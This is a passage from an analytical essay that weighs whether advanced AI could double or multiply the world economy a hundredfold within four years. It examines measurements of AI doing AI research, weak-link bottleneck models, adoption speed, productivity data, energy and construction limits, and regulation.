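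Much faster reproduction may be physically possible. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings, which would produce a 59-fold rise in about six weeks. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers the thermodynamic limits on physical growth and the fastest-reproducing organisms. Some bacteria copy themselves in under an hour, but they don't have to build chip factories, and weekly doubling would require machines unlike any that exist. The evidence for yearly doubling is much stronger because it comes from existing industries.

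### Measurements of the software loop in 2026

AI has begun to do a large share of AI research. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots to write short pieces, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out, in which Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them.

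The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

In April, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times as large as those it had observed to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that progress would double if AI had the same effect as making every researcher work about five times as fast. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as putting that figure at about eight. By Redwood's estimate, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace of progress.

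The reported gain is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues think so too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in a wider survey of technical workers. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

In a chart of OpenAI's spending figures that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. This is strong evidence that researchers find AI useful, but it is little evidence of how much research they produce with it, because the chart measures only their spending.

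METR tried to measure the output of AI research using a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve one of the latest versions, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements. An automated researcher would face the same difficulty.

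Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to test whether the loop could sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They assumed that research inputs and the efficiency of AI software both triple each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient. In past models, each 1% gain in efficiency appears to have added about 0.065 points to the index. A one-point improvement in AI must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point.

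The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point raised productivity by about 9% on average. One point of improvement would then produce about 0.6 of another, which would produce about a third of a point, and so on. In total, the loop would turn each point gained by other means into almost two and a half points, so it would speed up progress but not sustain an acceleration.

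That conclusion depends on inputs nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But the 9% figure is based on the fourfold gain that they consider an overestimate. Research inputs have also probably been growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

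Two of the paper's nine economists called the calculation "very loose" in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The average since early 2025 may also understate what the latest models add, because each new improvement seems to help researchers more than the last. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

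In the blog post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Test scores have improved faster since early 2024, but that alone doesn't show that the loop is responsible, because developers have also been buying more chips and hiring more people.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI; otherwise, the effect dies away. The speed of progress is not a reliable measure of this feedback, because progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

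Companies hold most of the data needed to tell these cases apart. Outsiders don't know, for example, how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast could be consistent with the lower ones, since such a system might not speed up progress much.

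Even a self-sustaining software loop might leave world output growing at its usual pace for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI from the broad ones needed across the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics, so it could become far better at AI research without becoming much better at running a hospital or repairing a power line.

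## What could keep growth slow

If AI becomes superb at research while people still repair the power lines, the repairs will eventually limit how much the economy can produce. A task like that is a bottleneck. To see how tight the limit is, suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of all work by a factor *A*, while the rest goes on at speed *B*. With today's output as 1, output becomes:

Y = 1/(s/A + (1 − s)/B)

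The denominator adds up the time spent on each kind of work. A cook who spends half an hour making a meal and half an hour washing up can at most double the number of meals by buying an oven that works instantly. If *A* grows without limit and *B* stays at 1, output approaches 1/(1 − *s*). Output therefore only doubles if AI speeds up half of all work, but it rises to 10 times its original level if AI speeds up 90%, and 100 times if it speeds up 99%.

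Even a small share of work that AI can't speed up could limit growth. If automated work took no time and the rest continued at today's speed, automating the first half of all work would double output, and so would going from 98% to 99%. A hundredfold rise would require automating at least 99%. If AI did that 99% a hundred times as fast as today, rather than instantly, output would rise about fiftyfold.

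*B* can rise above 1, because people can move to work that machines can't do. If AI took over half of all tasks and everyone who had done them switched to the other half, *B* would double and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. If AI took over 90% of tasks, the same switch would raise output a hundredfold. But an accountant can't become a surgeon or an electrician in a few months, and extra electricians need tools and buildings to work on. Within four years, the economy would probably get only part of this gain.

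### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993, partly inspired by the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, Jones gives a more general formula for what happens when machines do part of the economy's work with unlimited productivity:

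rise in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is that work's share of total spending, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to the simple one. As σ approaches 1, the rise grows without limit, because the economy can do without any particular task.

| What machines do with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
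|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Office and other mental work, a third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of everything | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, free and unlimited software would make the economy less than 1% larger. Doubling the economy would require machines to do 80% of everything, and a hundredfold rise would require 99.998%. In a later essay, Jones calculates that automating half of all inputs would raise output by 19%, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports. That result matches the formula with a σ of 0.2.

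These figures are low partly because the calculation keeps the output of all other work fixed. If AI does all mental work and the people who used to do it double the labour available for everything else, output rises by nearly 50% with the same capital and a σ of 0.3, compared with 19% if those people do nothing. The value of σ is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour, but it comes from decades of gradual change, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of all work suddenly became free.

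Jones and Tonetti then model automation that leads to more automation. Growth funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do, as they have in American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

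Even the fast version takes about forty years, which is why Jones and Tonetti say that weak links "tame" the explosion. But growth that rises to infinity must pass through 19% a year, enough for a doubling in four years, and 216% a year, enough for a hundredfold increase. Weak links in this model therefore only delay both. The fast version also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so the real economy is already well behind it.

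The slow version contains a surprise too. Its long-run growth rate is:

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth and Φ is the overall strength of the feedback. With Φ at 0.95 and *n* at 1%, the result is 19% a year, exactly enough to double output every four years. The economy takes a very long time to approach that rate, and the rate itself is fragile. If Φ were 0.9, it would be 9%, and if population grew by half a per cent a year, it would be half as high.

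If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both versions eventually falls to 0.5%, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not such tasks exist, so growth statistics from those years would not help determine whether they do.

### Whether robots would leave any slow tasks

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as teaching a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or caring for someone with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, disagrees and predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of those tasks that growth depends on. It argues that once robots can do general labour, factories can make up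 for a shortage of workers in a slow task by building more robots. The value of σ would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy.

The blog forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the fastest case in its version of Jones's model, growth is 13% a year, which would raise output by only 63% in four years. The blog attributes nearly all of this disagreement to the date when robots match a typical worker. Its forecast puts that date around the end of this decade, compared with the 2040s or later in Jones's slow case.

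This reply is logically sound, but the evidence for the date is thin. The date rests mainly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete at a computer, with only an assertion that the trend extends to physical work. Robots that can tie shoelaces in a laboratory are still some way from being able to rewire a house alone.

Another reply, from Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out things that would speed up growth. It treats all ideas as a single stock that improves every task, but in practice a company facing one expensive bottleneck has good reason to aim its research there. The model also has no digital workers that investment can multiply, and no way for AI to improve itself separately from the rest of technology. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is far easier than building a model with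 them. None of them would help if the bottleneck were a task that resisted research.

Some weak links might depend on taste, since people may always prefer human nurses, athletes and priests. That wouldn't stop robots from building steel mills, but it could hold down measured growth, because as other things become cheap, people would spend more of their income on whatever stays scarce. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt this objection, because an AI that could fully replace people should be able to provide much of what they like about human service.

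### The record of earlier technologies

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and some of them automated part of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate.

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth of 2% a year raises income only about 2.7-fold over half a century. On his blog, Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted on hearing that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper. Many would surely have expected growth far above 2%. Taylor also suggests that the whole run of inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. If so, AI might replace an exhausted source of growth and leave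 the overall rate unchanged.

The reply is that none of these inventions could replace human labour in general. An electric motor needed someone to run the machine it drove. A computer can invert a huge table of numbers in an instant, but people have to decide which table to invert and what to do with the answer. Jones (2026) gives the computer example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, despite having done as much as anyone to develop the case for a slow transition.

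To estimate how much past automation had achieved, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair. By their estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

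Automating another half of all tasks therefore mattered a great deal, but it kept growth going instead of speeding it up. This record is a poor guide to full automation because, under the simple bottleneck formula, most of the possible gain comes from tasks that no earlier technology could automate. Automating the first 81% of tasks multiplies output by about 5, and going from 81% to 99% multiplies it by another 19. The 2% record is strong evidence against a great acceleration from AI that assists people, but it includes no technology that could replace them.

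### How quickly people adopt AI

Offices and factories would still have to adopt a machine that could replace people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this will make the economic effects slow, "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products on it, spreading those products, and changing organisations to use them. A breakthrough in the first stage does not remove the delays in the others.

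Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and retrained the staff. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention, because AI must increasingly learn from use in the real world. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

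Those who expect fast growth answer that much of the delay came from fitting unfamiliar machines into work designed for people. An AI able to do a whole job could read the same manuals and join the same meetings as a new employee. If old companies were slow to adopt it, new ones could start with AI staff and undercut them. That might greatly shorten the delay in software or advertising, but it would help less in hospitals, where a new competitor needs buildings, licences and patients' trust.

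So far AI has spread quickly, but not deeply. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, AI would take another nine years to reach every firm. Use is much higher at big companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts recent use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. The survey counts any firm that used AI for a business function in the previous two weeks, so a company that drafts an occasional email with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt itself around the technology.

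Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). Among the users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce. The 86% is probably too high for small firms in general, because people who have taken a Goldman Sachs business course are not typical small-business owners. The gap between use and integration is more informative, and it is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

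### What the productivity figures show

If AI were already transforming production, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the United States, it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a 3.6% annual rate for that quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary widely and the Bureau often revises them. It had just raised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

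Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement is real, but it began before chatbots were widely known, and the pandemic disrupted the early part of the period. Even if AI caused the entire difference, it would add only about 3% to output over four years.

Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to show up in these figures. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson believed a productivity revival had started, though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it. He had found a few "power users" who finished in hours what used to take weeks. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that gains on individual tasks were not reaching the national statistics, but changed that view in March after a large upward revision. Mary Daly (2026), the president of the San Francisco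 Federal Reserve, is more cautious in *The AI Moment?*, where she says that the effect remains uncertain and that transformations take time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains on narrow tasks but "early and mixed" evidence for whole economies.

A large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and persuading people to install it. If AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by two-thirds at most. They could rise by less, because people may have to check far more code than before. The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much more software people get.

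### Delays that intelligence may not shorten

The remaining work often involves waiting. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Greater intelligence cannot make five years of patient follow-up take one year, though researchers can sometimes find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Governments can shorten other parts of the process. With COVID-19 vaccines, they beat the previous record of about four years by running stages of testing at the same time and paying for factories before the results were in.

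Slow experiments would hold back medicine and some engineering more than the whole economy, because copying a working steel mill needs no new discovery. But the copy still takes time to build. A hundredfold rise in four years is a tenfold rise every two years, so a power station that takes two years to build would open in an economy ten times larger than when it was ordered. Builders would have to order ten times what they currently needed and pay for it out of current output. If the economy instead doubled in four years, it would be only 41% larger when the power station opened, which planners could handle.

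Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years would only slightly lower growth in their model. But they were testing whether growth could exceed 30% a year, and a delay that does little to prevent that can be a severe obstacle to reaching 216%.

When the United States mobilized for the Second World War, its annual production of military aircraft rose sixteenfold, from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, but official figures show total output rising by only about 75%. That is still close to a doubling in four years, achieved mostly with existing technology. However, the country started with high unemployment and idle factories, conditions that would be hard to repeat, and the 75% figure depends on the values officials assigned to weapons that had no market price.

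Energy is a harder constraint. The world uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) on average. If economic output rose a hundredfold and energy use per unit of output stayed the same, the world would need 2,000 terawatts. Solar farms supplying that much would cover two-thirds of the Earth's land, assuming they produced 20 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Nuclear power would need less space, but its waste heat would be about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

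At today's efficiency, even doubling the world's output would require about 20 terawatts more power, or solar farms the size of Egypt. The panels installed worldwide in 2024 produce only about 0.1 terawatts on average, so building enough within four years would require construction to speed up dozens of times. Growth would need less energy if most of it came from things that use little, and some new products might use hardly any. Technology could also reduce the energy that existing products need, as it has for lighting, but furnaces, ships and farms can't all improve that much within four years.

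### Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

Governments could also stop fast growth on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu take this seriously but think it would require lasting agreement among nearly all countries. Any country that allowed AI workers could become far richer than its neighbours. A ban would also become harder to enforce every year, because training AI gets cheaper as chips and software improve.

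That argument applies best to a ban on AI itself. Ordinary rules on building, medicine and employment can slow an economy without any treaty, as long as most countries keep them. Many rich countries already make it slow and expensive to build houses and power lines, though they would gain from having more of both. A country might drop such rules quickly if it saw its rivals doubling their output, but voters do not always choose growth.

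Jones gives a reason why people might demand limits on AI before they see much benefit from it. AI may have to automate nearly every weak link before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone who used AI to disable the financial system or misuse a virology laboratory could do enormous damage while growth was still normal. A serious attack might lead to strict controls or directly reduce output.

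Growth could still be fast by today's standards under a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's scenario caps growth at one doubling a year, which would rule out a hundredfold rise in four years but allow a doubling in that time.

### The limits of matter and energy

Growth can't continue at any steady percentage rate forever, no matter how good the technology or how loose the rules. Karnofsky calculates that 8,200 years of growth at 2% would multiply the world economy by about 3 × 10^70. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

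One objection is that value can grow without more matter, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and suppose every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach even that total in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) Karnofsky doesn't call this a proof, but it means that anyone who expects 2% growth to last ten thousand years has to explain how it could.

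The ceiling on output is far too high to prevent a short burst of growth. Reaching 10^70 times today's output would take about 232 doublings, and a hundredfold rise takes fewer than seven. Karnofsky notes that the economy could double every year for up to 250 years, or every month for up to 20 years, before it reached the limit. The calculation shows that today's growth rate is temporary, but not whether growth will next rise or fall.

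Over four years, limits on Earth would constrain growth far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The planet absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use, so energy use could double between 12 and 13 times before reaching that level. A single hundredfold rise in economic output at today's energy efficiency would use up more than half of those doublings.

### Which rises the objections rule out

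A hundredfold rise and a doubling differ so much in size that an objection can be decisive against one and weak against the other.

| Objection | Hundredfold rise in four years | Doubling in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links (σ = 0.5, no change in other work) | impossible if 1% or more of the economy resists automation | impossible only if half or more resists |
| The 2% record | no precedent; weak evidence if AI can replace people | the same |
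| Adoption that takes decades | impossible | impossible |
| Construction and energy | impossible with anything like today's factories and power stations | very difficult, but possible |
| Slow experiments | prevent it wherever growth depends on new discoveries | slow some industries |
| Regulation and slowdowns | a cap of one doubling a year is enough | need strict and widespread limits |
| Limits of the galaxy | no obstacle | no obstacle |

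The case against a hundredfold rise is strong because one serious obstacle is enough to prevent it. Machines would have to do nearly all essential work, companies would have to adopt them almost at once, and industry would have to copy itself faster than any existing factory system could. Even if robots could do everything, energy would still be a problem.

A four-year doubling would still be possible if people continued to do a fifth of the work, or even half if σ is 0.5, and if factories took more than a year to copy themselves. Slow adoption is the most serious objection, but it weakens with time, because the four years could begin after companies had spent twenty years reorganising around AI.
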